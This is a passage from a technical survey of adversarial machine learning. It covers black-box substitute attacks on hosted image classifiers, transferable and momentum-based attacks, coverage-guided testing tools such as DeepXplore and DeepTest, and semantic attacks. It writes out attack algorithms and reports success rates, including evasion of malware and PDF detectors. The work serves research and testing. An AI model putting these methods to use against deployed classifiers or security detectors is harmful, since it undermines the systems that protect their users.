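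1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a network design that suits the task.
3. Ask the victim to label every input collected so far.
4. Train the substitute on those labels.
5. For each input x, add a new input x + λ·sign(∇ₓF(x)), where F is the substitute's output for the label the victim gave and λ is a step size. Then return to step 3.

Step 5 doubles the collection each time by adding a shifted copy of each input. The shift is in a direction that changes the substitute's output quickly, so the victim's labels for the copies help locate the victim's decision boundaries. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying the victim with random noise, but substitutes trained that way failed to learn.

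Their main victim was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, which trained networks automatically on data its customers uploaded. Starting from 150 MNIST test images, the team ran six rounds and got a substitute with only 81.20% accuracy, but FGSM examples made on it with ε = 0.3 fooled the MetaMind network 84.24% of the time. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy was 67.00% and the transfer rate was 78.72%. They then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, as the substitute. With 800 queries to each, their examples fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

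These rates cover all 10,000 test images, including those the victim model misclassified before the attack (about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for the other two). If those images stayed misclassified, excluding them would lower each rate by at most one percentage point.

The three target models were easier to attack than readers might expect from the company names. The team had trained all three on MNIST with the services' automatic tools, and Amazon's was a logistic regression. The attacks also allowed large perturbations. The transfer rate against a network the team trained on its own machine was 85.22% at ε = 0.5 but only 22.35% at ε = 0.25.

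A substitute does not have to be accurate to produce attacks that transfer well. On German traffic signs in 43 classes, adversarial examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as or better than those from two substitutes with 71.42%. Papernot and colleagues also describe the choice of network design as having limited impact, which seems to understate its effect a little. At ε = 0.4, nine designs had transfer rates from 43.48% to 75.74%. The best had the same design as the victim, and the three worst lacked convolutional layers, the usual building block of image classifiers. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to other kinds of victim model. Neural networks and logistic regression both worked as substitutes for every kind studied except decision trees.

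Transferred examples can also reveal that a defence is weaker than it looks. Papernot and colleagues trained a victim on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and then attacked it with ε = 0.3. FGSM examples computed on the victim itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, while those computed on a substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. The lower white-box rate doesn't show that the victim was robust, because an attacker who knows the weights could also train a substitute. The victim's gradient no longer pointed towards its errors, an effect that Papernot and colleagues call gradient masking. They found the same effect with defensive distillation. Training with ε = 0.3 did protect the victim against attacks with ε = 0.3, which succeeded 0.91% of the time when computed on the victim and 1.31% when computed on a substitute.

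### Targeted transfer and ensembles

Untargeted attacks transfer much more easily than targeted ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested both in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, using five ImageNet networks, including three ResNets that differ mainly in depth. They used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly, and gave each photograph a target label very different in meaning from its true one.

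They first attacked one network at a time. They then attacked four together and used the fifth as the victim. For a targeted attack on an ensemble, they minimised

−log( α₁p₁(t | x′) + … + α₄p₄(t | x′) )

where pᵢ(t | x′) is the probability that network i gives to the target t, and the weights αᵢ are all equal. They reasoned that a change that fools several networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

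| Surrogate | Goal | Root mean square change, out of 255 | Success on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | any wrong label | about 23 | 61–95% |
| One network | chosen label | about 23 | 0–4% |
| Four networks | any wrong label | about 17 | 94–100% |
| Four networks | chosen label | about 30 | 11–46% |

When the targeted attack used one surrogate, the victim almost never gave the target label, even though the surrogate always did. The attack that used four networks also made larger changes, but their size probably doesn't explain its success, because Liu and colleagues saw no improvement when they enlarged the changes in the single-network attack.

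All these changes are large. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a root mean square change of at most 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, about a third of what the single-network attacks used. Examples with a root mean square change below 2 fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly to others.

The ensemble's targeted success rate was 38% to 46% when the victim was a ResNet, but 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. ResNet victims may have been easier to fool because two of the surrogates were also ResNets. With a single surrogate, however, using a model from the same family gave no clear advantage. Examples from VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 about as often as examples from the other ResNets did. The choice of surrogates could matter because adding a model doesn't always change the attack. In the four-pixel example, adding victim 1 to the surrogate leaves the sign of every weight unchanged,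 so the ensemble would produce the same attack and still fail on victim 2.

Liu and colleagues also submitted their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without having queried it before or knowing anything about its models or training data. Of the targeted images made on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the true content and 2% received labels close to the target. For images made on an ensemble, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple" for a photograph of rose hips whose target was "stupa", a Buddhist monument. Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's, so the team had to judge which labels were close to the target.

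### Momentum

Taking more steps makes an attack stronger on the surrogate but can make it weaker on other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that repeated FGSM overfits. It finds an input whose loss is high only on the surrogate, much as a model can fit quirks of its training data. Single-step FGSM underfits because it assumes the loss changes linearly over too long a distance.

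Their attack, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), keeps a running total g of past gradients, which starts at zero. Each of its T steps makes two updates:

gᵏ⁺¹ = μ·gᵏ + ∇ₓL(xᵏ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xᵏ, y)‖₁

xᵏ⁺¹ = xᵏ + α·sign(gᵏ⁺¹), with α = ε/T

At each step, the attack computes the gradient at the current image and divides it by the sum of its absolute values, so that steps with large gradients don't dominate. It multiplies the running total of past gradients by μ and adds the new one. It then moves each pixel by α in the direction of the total's sign. Because α is ε/T, T steps can't exceed the budget ε, and the attack needs no projection.

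With μ = 0, MI-FGSM is the same as repeated FGSM. With μ = 1, which worked best, every past gradient counts equally. Suppose one pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1. Repeated FGSM brightens the pixel twice and then darkens it. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 uses the running totals 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, so it brightens the pixel all three times.

Dong and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their networks classified correctly, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. These are the untargeted success rates with Inception v3 as the surrogate:

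| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Repeated FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Dong and colleagues argue that momentum keeps the steps pointing in similar directions, which carries the image past small regions of error that only the surrogate has. They confirmed that successive steps were more alike with momentum. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still explains the gain this way. Dong and colleagues also mention that MI-FGSM may use more of its perturbation budget, because pixels that keep moving in one direction end up further from where they started. This can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε and transfers less well than MI-FGSM.

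Momentum works well with ensembles. Dong and colleagues averaged the networks' scores before converting them to probabilities. The resulting attacks transferred better than those made by averaging the losses or, as Liu and colleagues had done, the probabilities. When three ordinary networks served as surrogates and a fourth was attacked, MI-FGSM succeeded on 69.6% to 87.9% of images, compared with 43.5% to 72.1% for repeated FGSM. The method won both the untargeted and targeted attack contests at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference.

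Three of the networks remained difficult to fool. They had gone through ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other networks to the training data. With six surrogates, MI-FGSM fooled them on 23.3% to 40.3% of images. Its targeted version had a budget three times as large, at 48/255, but reached the chosen label on only 11.4% to 17.6% of images for ordinary victims and fewer than 1% for the adversarially trained ones.

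### Similar weights

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy extended their linearity argument to explain why attacks transfer between models. If networks behave almost linearly, an attack only has to move the input far enough in a direction that broadly agrees with the attacked model's gradient. They suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, which would have nearly the same weights whichever sample of the data it learned from. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* illustrates this similarity in weights with two logistic regressions trained on different sets of handwritten 3s and 7s.

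The linear account also predicts that different models should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network for MNIST and gave them to two shallow models: a linear model and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to stored patterns and is far from linear. Counting only cases where both models being compared were wrong, the linear model gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The difference supports the linear account. But 54.3% is far above the 11% expected if the nine wrong digits were equally likely, so models can share errors for other reasons, perhaps because some digits look alike. The RBF network also agreed with the linear model 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took to mean that the RBF network is partly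 linear.

Liu and colleagues found evidence against this account on ImageNet. The gradients of their five networks were almost at right angles to one another, which would be unlikely if the networks had nearly identical weights. The decision boundaries still lined up well in the one case they plotted, a two-dimensional slice of the input space through a photograph of an anemone fish.

An angle near 90 degrees between two networks' gradients is only weak evidence that the gradients are unrelated, because random directions in a space of so many dimensions are even closer to perpendicular. For images with 150,000 values, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.003 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.03 would still look close to zero, but it would be ten times larger than expected by chance. Single steps along one network's gradient also fooled other networks far more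 often than random noise did, so the gradients must have had something useful in common.

### Gradient alignment and model complexity

Demontis and colleagues treated the question as one of measurement. By approximating the victim's loss as linear around the original input, they identified three quantities that govern transfer:

- the size of the victim's input gradient
- the alignment between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's
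- the variability of the surrogate's loss, meaning how much it would change if the surrogate had learned from a different sample of data

The four-pixel models show how the first two factors combine. If an attacker moves the image a distance ε in L2 along the surrogate's gradient, a linear victim's lead falls by ε times the length of the victim's gradient times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Victim 1 has a gradient of length 2.65 and a cosine of 0.96, so with ε = 0.25 its lead falls by 0.63 and its label changes. Victim 2 has a longer gradient, 3, but a cosine of 0.74, so its lead falls by 0.55 and its label stays the same.

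The third quantity makes complexity a drawback in a surrogate. A complex model's loss can have many small peaks that depend on its particular training data, and an attack that climbs one of them may fail even on the same kind of model trained on other data. Dong and colleagues added momentum with the same problem in mind. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' slice through the anemone fish photograph, the region VGG-16 classifies correctly has a small hole that the other networks lack.

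Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with models from logistic regression to deep networks. Better-aligned surrogates transferred better, simpler surrogates usually transferred better than complex ones, and victims with larger gradients were easier to fool. The substitutes that Papernot and colleagues trained only partly match the finding about simpler surrogates. With 800 queries, attacks from the logistic regression substitute transferred better than those from the deep one to both Amazon's and Google's classifiers, but with 6,400 queries the deep substitute did slightly better on Amazon's and clearly better on Google's.

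The three quantities also help explain why transfer is lopsided. In Liu and colleagues' untargeted tests, examples made on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, but examples made on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 only 61% of the time. The angle between two gradients is the same in both directions, so alignment alone can't produce this difference. Demontis and colleagues don't explain why separately trained models should have aligned gradients.

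### Shared features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that the models learn the same real patterns from the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

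It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change within the budget:

average of [ the smallest y·f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but a small change to an image can turn it against the correct label. Training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, so networks learn these features as well as ears and tails. If two networks learn similar non-robust features, a change that reverses them in one network will also affect the other.

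"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) describes an experiment in which a network was trained on images whose labels look wrong. For each training image, the researchers chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", even though a person could see nothing cat-like in it. A new network trained only on these images still achieved good accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test images.

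In one version, the target depended on the original class, so all images of dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would then label real dogs as cats and fail the test. It could learn to recognise real cats only from the perturbations in the training images, so those perturbations must contain patterns that real cats also have.

Ilyas and colleagues also built training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a much more robust network. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the findings, this network was also less accurate on natural images, as one would expect if the missing features were useful.

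This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, because the experimenters changed the supposed cause and observed the result. It doesn't cover every adversarial example, however. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features and from which a network can't learn to classify ordinary images.

The account also needs to fit Liu and colleagues' finding that targeted labels almost never transfer from a single surrogate, since a perturbation containing real features of the target class might be expected to produce that label in a second network too. Each perturbation probably contains only a weak signal shared between networks, mixed with much that is specific to the surrogate. A network trained on tens of thousands of such images can learn the shared signal, while a victim network given just one image has to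 choose among 1,000 labels. Attacking several networks at once favours the signal they share, which would explain why ensembles help targeted attacks so much.

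## 2017 to 2018: neuron coverage as a goal for generated inputs

The attacks described so far look for an error in one image at a time. A thousand runs may produce images that all exploit the same weakness, and the attack success rate would not show it. Software testers have a similar problem, since a thousand tests may all run the same few lines of a program. They measure this with code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks with a tool of the same name, which alters inputs both to cause errors and to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive.

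### From lines of code to neurons

The simplest measure, statement coverage, is the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) mentions a space-engineering standard that requires 100% statement coverage for software at two critical levels. Low coverage shows that part of a program is untested, but high coverage doesn't prove that the program works, because a statement can work on one value and fail on another. Sun (2019) considers it debatable how far coverage ensures that a program works correctly.

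Pei, Wang and colleagues explain in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* that statement coverage is meaningless for a neural network, because any single input runs all the code and what the network has learned is in its weights. DeepXplore therefore counts the neurons that inputs activate, on the reasoning that each neuron tends to respond to a different feature of the input. In tests on 15 networks, ten randomly chosen inputs always ran 100% of the code but never activated more than 34% of the neurons.

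The neuron coverage of a test suite T is

NCov(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

where N is the set of all neurons, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, and t is a threshold. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x" instead of "for at least one x", but the text later in the paper counts a neuron as covered if a single input activates it. Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione (2019), in *CAGFuzz*, copied the formula with the slip.

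Pei and colleagues give the example of an eight-neuron network that tells cars from faces. A picture of a red car activates five of the neurons, so coverage is 5/8. If a second picture activates four neurons, including two that the first left inactive, the two pictures together have a coverage of 7/8. The printed formula would instead give 2/8, because only two neurons are activated by both pictures. Under that formula, adding a test could never raise coverage.

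How much an input adds to coverage depends on which neurons the rest of the test suite already activates. Pei and colleagues measured this overlap on LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons, where one image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 46. A pair of images therefore covers about 35% of the network's neurons if the digits match and about 45% if they differ.

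Neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so it doesn't measure which neurons activate together. To explain why random tests are inadequate, Pei and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a clown's face for a car because the face activates both a "nose" neuron and a "red" neuron. But a test suite with an ordinary face and a red car already covers both neurons, so adding the clown's face would not increase their coverage.

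### The search

DeepXplore needs the weights of at least two networks trained for the same task. It works as follows:

1. Take an unlabelled input, the seed, to which all the networks give the same class c.
2. Choose one network j at random.
3. Choose a neuron n that no input has activated so far.
4. Compute the gradient of the objective below with respect to the input.
5. Change the gradient so that the step obeys a rule about realistic inputs, and take the step.
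6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until network j and the others disagree. Then add the input to the test suite, update the record of active neurons, and go on to the next seed.

The search ends when the suite reaches the desired coverage. The objective is to maximise

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁·F_j(x)[c] + λ₂·f_n(x)

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The first term keeps the other networks confident in c, the second makes network j less confident in it, and the third activates the chosen neuron. A larger λ₁ puts more effort into changing network j's answer. A larger λ₂ favours coverage over disagreement. Most of the main experiments used λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1.

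Without the first and third terms, this would be close to an ordinary untargeted attack on network j. The first term makes the search avoid changes that fool every network at once.

### Disagreement in place of a label

DeepXplore counts an input as a success when the networks disagree about it. Software engineers call this differential testing. They run programs that should do the same job, such as two compilers, and treat any difference in output as a sign of a bug, so they don't have to specify the right answer.

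The three models from the four-pixel transfer example show what this can and can't detect. Model 1 is the surrogate, and models 2 and 3 are the victims. All three assign the original image the correct label, A.

| Change to the four pixels | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Disagreement? | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.15, −0.15, −0.15, 0) | A | A | B | yes | A |
| (−0.15, 0.15, −0.15, 0.15) | B | B | A | yes | B |
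| (−0.2, 0, −0.2, 0.2) | B | B | B | no | B |

With the first change, the test works as intended, and the model that disagrees with the others is wrong. With the second, the model that disagrees is right, so a majority vote would give the image the wrong label. With the third, all the models make the same mistake, so the test doesn't detect it.

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that DeepXplore can't find errors that all the networks share. They expect such errors to be rare because developers usually build and train their networks independently. But transfer attacks often fool several separately trained networks with one image. DeepXplore also requires only that the networks agree on the seed's label, so they may all be wrong. If they are, a later disagreement may mean that network j has started to classify the input correctly.

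The search is also harder when the networks are too similar. Pei and colleagues compared LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, with slightly different versions of itself. When the training sets differed by one image, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. It needed 616 steps on average when the sets differed by 100 images, and 257 when they differed by 10,000.

### A budget made of rules

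DeepXplore's perturbation budget restricts what kind of change it may make. Step 5 of the search applies one of these rules:

- Lighting: every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount. The average of the gradient decides which.
- One rectangle: only pixels inside a single small rectangle may change, as if something blocked part of the camera. DeepXplore may place it anywhere.
- Dirt on the lens: several tiny square patches may become darker, but not brighter.
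- Android apps: DeepXplore may add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and permissions. It may not remove any or touch the code, so the app keeps working.
- PDF files: each feature, such as the file's size or its number of fonts, may change only in ways that earlier work on evading PDF malware detectors allowed.

A rule like this can change which error is easiest to cause. In the three-class version of the four-pixel image, changing each pixel separately reaches label B at a distance of 0.1 and label C at 0.2. Under the lighting rule, all four pixels must change together. Darkening them still reduces A's lead over C by 4 per unit, but reduces its lead over B by only 2, because two of the four coefficients for that lead are negative. The label now changes to C at 0.2, while reaching B would require 0.3.

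The lighting rule limits the form of the change but not its size. A photograph clearly keeps its label if every pixel is slightly darker, but it may not if the image is almost black.

*CAGFuzz*, a later coverage-guided generator, has a different safeguard. It passes the original and altered images through VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet, and keeps the altered image only if the cosine similarity between their feature vectors is above 0.9. This assumes that images with similar VGG-19 features also look similar to people, which is doubtful given how easily small changes fool such networks.

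### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets: handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs, frames from a driving video, PDF files and Android apps. From 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found the fewest inputs that caused disagreement for one of the PDF malware detectors (789) and the most for the three Android detectors (2,000 each). It took less than a second per input on average on a laptop. One driving network correctly turned left on a road scene, but turned right, towards the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

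To compare coverage, the team generated a number of inputs equal to 1% of each test set. DeepXplore's inputs activated 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial inputs made with the method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The tool could also reach 100% coverage within seconds or minutes, but for the three image datasets this excludes the fully connected layers, whose neurons were very hard to activate.

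These comparisons don't show how much the coverage term itself contributes. Pei and colleagues tested that separately on MNIST, by running DeepXplore with λ₂ = 1 and with λ₂ = 0, which switches the term off:

| Run | Coverage, off → on | Disagreements found, off → on | "Diversity", off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
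| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

With the term on, coverage was only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points higher, and the tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues argue that this is a good trade, because many disagreements can have the same underlying cause and the inputs found with the term on were more diverse. But they measured diversity as the average L1 distance (the sum of the absolute pixel changes) between each generated image and its seed. That distance is a poor measure of how much the generated images differ from one another. Under the lighting rule, which the team used for most of its image experiments, it mainly reflects how much brighter or darker the images became.

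The inputs were also useful for training. Pei and colleagues added 100 generated digits, labeled by majority vote, to the 60,000 training images of three LeNet classifiers and trained for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than when they added the same number of random or adversarial images. The classifiers started with 98.3% to 99.0% accuracy, so they could gain less than two points on ordinary test digits.

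In another experiment, the team used disagreement between two networks to find mislabelled training data. They trained one LeNet-5 on clean digits and another on a set in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. DeepXplore generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1. The team then searched the training set for the digits most similar to these images and found 95.6% of the mislabelled ones. They don't report how many correctly labelled digits the search also returned.

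### DeepTest: rain, fog and steering angles

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested one network at a time, so they didn't need several to compare. They used three high-placed entries from a competition to predict a car's steering angle from camera images. Their tool has nine image transformations: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blurring, fog and rain. Some of these can't be differentiated, so DeepTest tries random combinations instead of following a gradient. It applies two transformations with random settings and keeps the resulting image if it activates new neurons. It then alters that image further, trying the successful transformations first.

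Applying seven of the transformations one at a time, with ten settings each, turned 100 video frames into 7,000 images and raised coverage of one network in an entry called Chauffeur from 46% to 75%. The guided search reached 88% with 254 images. In the largest part of another entry, Rambo, the original frames already activated 97% of the neurons, so coverage could not rise much further.

It is less clear whether these extra neurons matter for driving. Tian and colleagues justify using coverage by its statistically significant correlation with the steering angle. The correlation was strong for one entry (0.78) but weak for the other two (−0.10 and −0.11). With enough images, even correlations that weak are statistically significant.

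To decide what counts as an error, DeepTest uses a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a program's output should behave when its input changes in a known way. Fog, for instance, shouldn't change how a car steers. Since several slightly different angles can be safe, the rule leaves some room:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ·MSE

Here θ̂ is the human driver's angle for the original frame, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original frames. An image that breaks the rule counts as an error. Chauffeur's MSE was 0.06. If the team calculated it on the scale of the network's outputs, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, then λ = 5 allows the network's angle to differ from the human driver's by almost 14 degrees.

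With λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors:

| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple transformation | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Coverage-guided combinations | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |

Almost two-thirds of the total comes from one network in fog. The coverage-guided search contributed 13%, but the rows don't allow a fair comparison between methods because the team filtered only the simple transformations. Large rotations and shifts can change the correct angle, so the team left out simple transformations that raised a network's average error by too much.

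The counts also depend heavily on λ. As λ rises from 1 to 10, errors from simple transformations fall from 23,391 to 3, while those from fog fall only from 9,018 to 2,801, so the steering errors in fog are much larger. Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors themselves and judged 130 to be false alarms, where the steering was safe. They describe this check as subjective and approximate.

They also retrained Epoch on two-thirds of the rain and fog images. On the remaining third, its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The training and test images used the same artificial effects, so these results don't show how Epoch would do in real weather.

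### DeepGauge: finer measures

DeepXplore's measure treats a neuron as either active or inactive. Ma and colleagues wanted to record how strongly each neuron responds. They ran the training data through the network and noted every neuron's lowest and highest output. They then defined five criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Divide each neuron's training range into k equal sections. What share of all sections does the suite reach? |
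| Neuron boundary coverage | Each neuron has a region below its training range and one above it. What share of these regions does the suite reach? |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | What share of neurons exceed the top of their training range at least once? |
| Top-k neuron coverage | What share of neurons are among the k most active in their layer at least once? |
| Top-k neuron patterns | How many different combinations of top-k neurons, taken across all layers, does the suite produce? |

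Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 2 in training, and four test images give outputs of 0.1, 0.3, 1.2 and 2.4. With a threshold of 0 and no rescaling, DeepXplore's measure counts the neuron as covered after the first image, and the other three don't change the result. Multisection coverage with k = 4 divides the training range into four sections, each 0.5 wide. The first two outputs fall in the same section and the third falls in another, so the coverage is 2/4. The fourth output is above the training range, so it counts towards both the boundary and strong activation criteria.

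Ma and colleagues measured coverage in five networks on ordinary test images, and again after adding an equal number of adversarial ones. Coverage generally rose, and they took this as a sign that higher coverage gives a better chance of finding defects. However, the second suite was twice as large, and adding inputs can never lower coverage. The pattern criterion is especially sensitive to the number of inputs. In a network as large as ResNet-50, the number of patterns is almost the same as the number of images. With k = 1, 5,000 ordinary images produced 4,999 patterns, and 10,000 images produced 9,998.

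The larger suite can't explain all of the increase in coverage, because the increase varied greatly between attacks. On ResNet-50, strong neuron activation coverage was 4.7% for the ordinary images. Adding images from repeated FGSM raised it to 13.1%, but adding the same number from the Carlini–Wagner attack raised it only to 5.4%. Repeated FGSM therefore pushes many neurons beyond their training range. The Carlini–Wagner images rarely do this but still fool the network, so a network can fail while its neurons stay within that range.

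Ma and colleagues also tested DeepXplore's measure, with four thresholds between 0 and 0.75. It gave almost the same coverage for ordinary and adversarial images in every case. They blame two design choices:

- All neurons have the same threshold, although their typical outputs differ. A neuron whose outputs are always small may never count as active.
- DeepXplore rescales the outputs of each layer to run from 0 to 1, separately for every input. Outputs of 0, 1, 2 and 4 become 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but so do outputs of 0, 10, 20 and 40. An unusually strong response disappears.

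DeepXplore's inputs achieved 34.4% higher coverage than random inputs and 33.2% higher coverage than adversarial ones, so random and adversarial inputs must have covered about the same number of neurons. Pei and colleagues concluded that adversarial inputs explore too little of a network, while Ma and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage is too coarse to detect what adversarial inputs do. The coverage figures are consistent with both conclusions. Ma and colleagues also caution that raising coverage, even by their own criteria, doesn't necessarily uncover new defects. Other researchers began to test whether it does in 2019.

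## 2017 to 2020: semantic attacks that change colour, pose and attributes

DeepXplore's lighting rule allowed large changes to an image's pixel values, as long as every pixel changed by the same amount. From 2017, several research groups built attacks around changes of this kind. These attacks search over properties people can name, such as the angle of an object, the hue of a photograph or whether a face has glasses, on the assumption that the correct label stays the same.

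On the four-pixel image, darkening every pixel by 0.25 cuts A's lead over B from 0.6 to 0.1 and A's lead over C from 0.8 to −0.2, so the label becomes C. This change exceeds the L-infinity bound of 0.15, within which the attacker could not produce the label C, but the attacker chooses only one number instead of four. This restriction also rules out the label B, which uniform darkening never produces.

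### What pixel distance leaves out

Tramèr and colleagues' picture of a goldfinch replaced by a pineapple showed that a norm bound can be too lenient, but a bound can also be too strict. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of shifting an image by one pixel. People barely notice the shift, but for most images it is a large change in any Lp norm. In a pattern of black and white stripes one pixel wide, it changes every pixel from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

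A larger budget ε doesn't help, because any budget large enough to include the shifted image also includes images that look nothing like the original. No value of ε separates visible changes from invisible ones, because whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

The norm bound does make labelling easy, because any image close enough to a labelled one gets the same label without anyone having to look at it. Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, explain that he, Shlens and Szegedy meant the bound as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. The best defences train directly against the bound, and Gilmer and colleagues argue that the resulting robustness has not carried over.

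### What real attackers need

Many papers on defences described small perturbations as a security threat. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attacker would have to keep a change small, and sorted attackers by what they can submit:

- **An indistinguishable change to a given input.** Nobody may be able to see the difference. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need this and found no convincing case.
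- **A change that preserves content.** Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to evade a copyright filter. The viewers will put up with it.
- **Any input that looks unsuspicious.** A person banned from a building can wear any disguise that doesn't alarm the guards.
- **Any input with a certain content.** Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run.
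- **Any input at all.** A thief can hold whatever they like in front of a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition.

They also criticise researchers' favourite example, a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. An attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

Some attackers can submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, and many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on such inputs. Goodfellow gives a different view in a subsection of his own. He argues that for security it also matters whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and shared between models, and norm-bounded attacks find errors of this kind.

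Gilmer and colleagues tried two crude attacks on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD. People could still read the digits after both attacks. One changed only background pixels more than two steps from any bright part of the digit, and reduced accuracy to zero. The other drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no access to the weights and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

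This is a strong argument against presenting norm-bounded robustness as security. The norm bound can still be useful for studying how networks work, which the paper accepts as a separate reason for the research. The same test is also a problem for most semantic attacks, because they start from a given photograph and often need the victim's gradient, while the boxing pirate neither has nor needs a gradient.

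The main semantic attacks of these years differ in what they adjust and in what limits them:

| Attack | What the search adjusts | Limit | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and translation | one angle and two shifts | 30° and about 10% of the image size | any wrong label |
| Spatial warping | two displacements per pixel | a penalty on uneven movement, with no fixed maximum | one chosen wrong label |
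| Colour shift | one hue shift and one saturation shift | any hue; a saturation range that widens with each try | any label except the model's first answer |
| Attribute editing | one to six attribute values | whatever the editing network can draw | the other of two labels |
| SemanticAdv | one mixing weight per entry of a feature map | each weight between 0 and 1 | a match with one chosen person |
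| Generation from scratch | the random numbers fed to an image generator | a penalty for moving far from a random starting point | any label except the one requested |

### Rotation and translation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. With only three parameters, they could try 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations per image. They compared this grid search with cheaper methods by the accuracy that each left an ordinary network:

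| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
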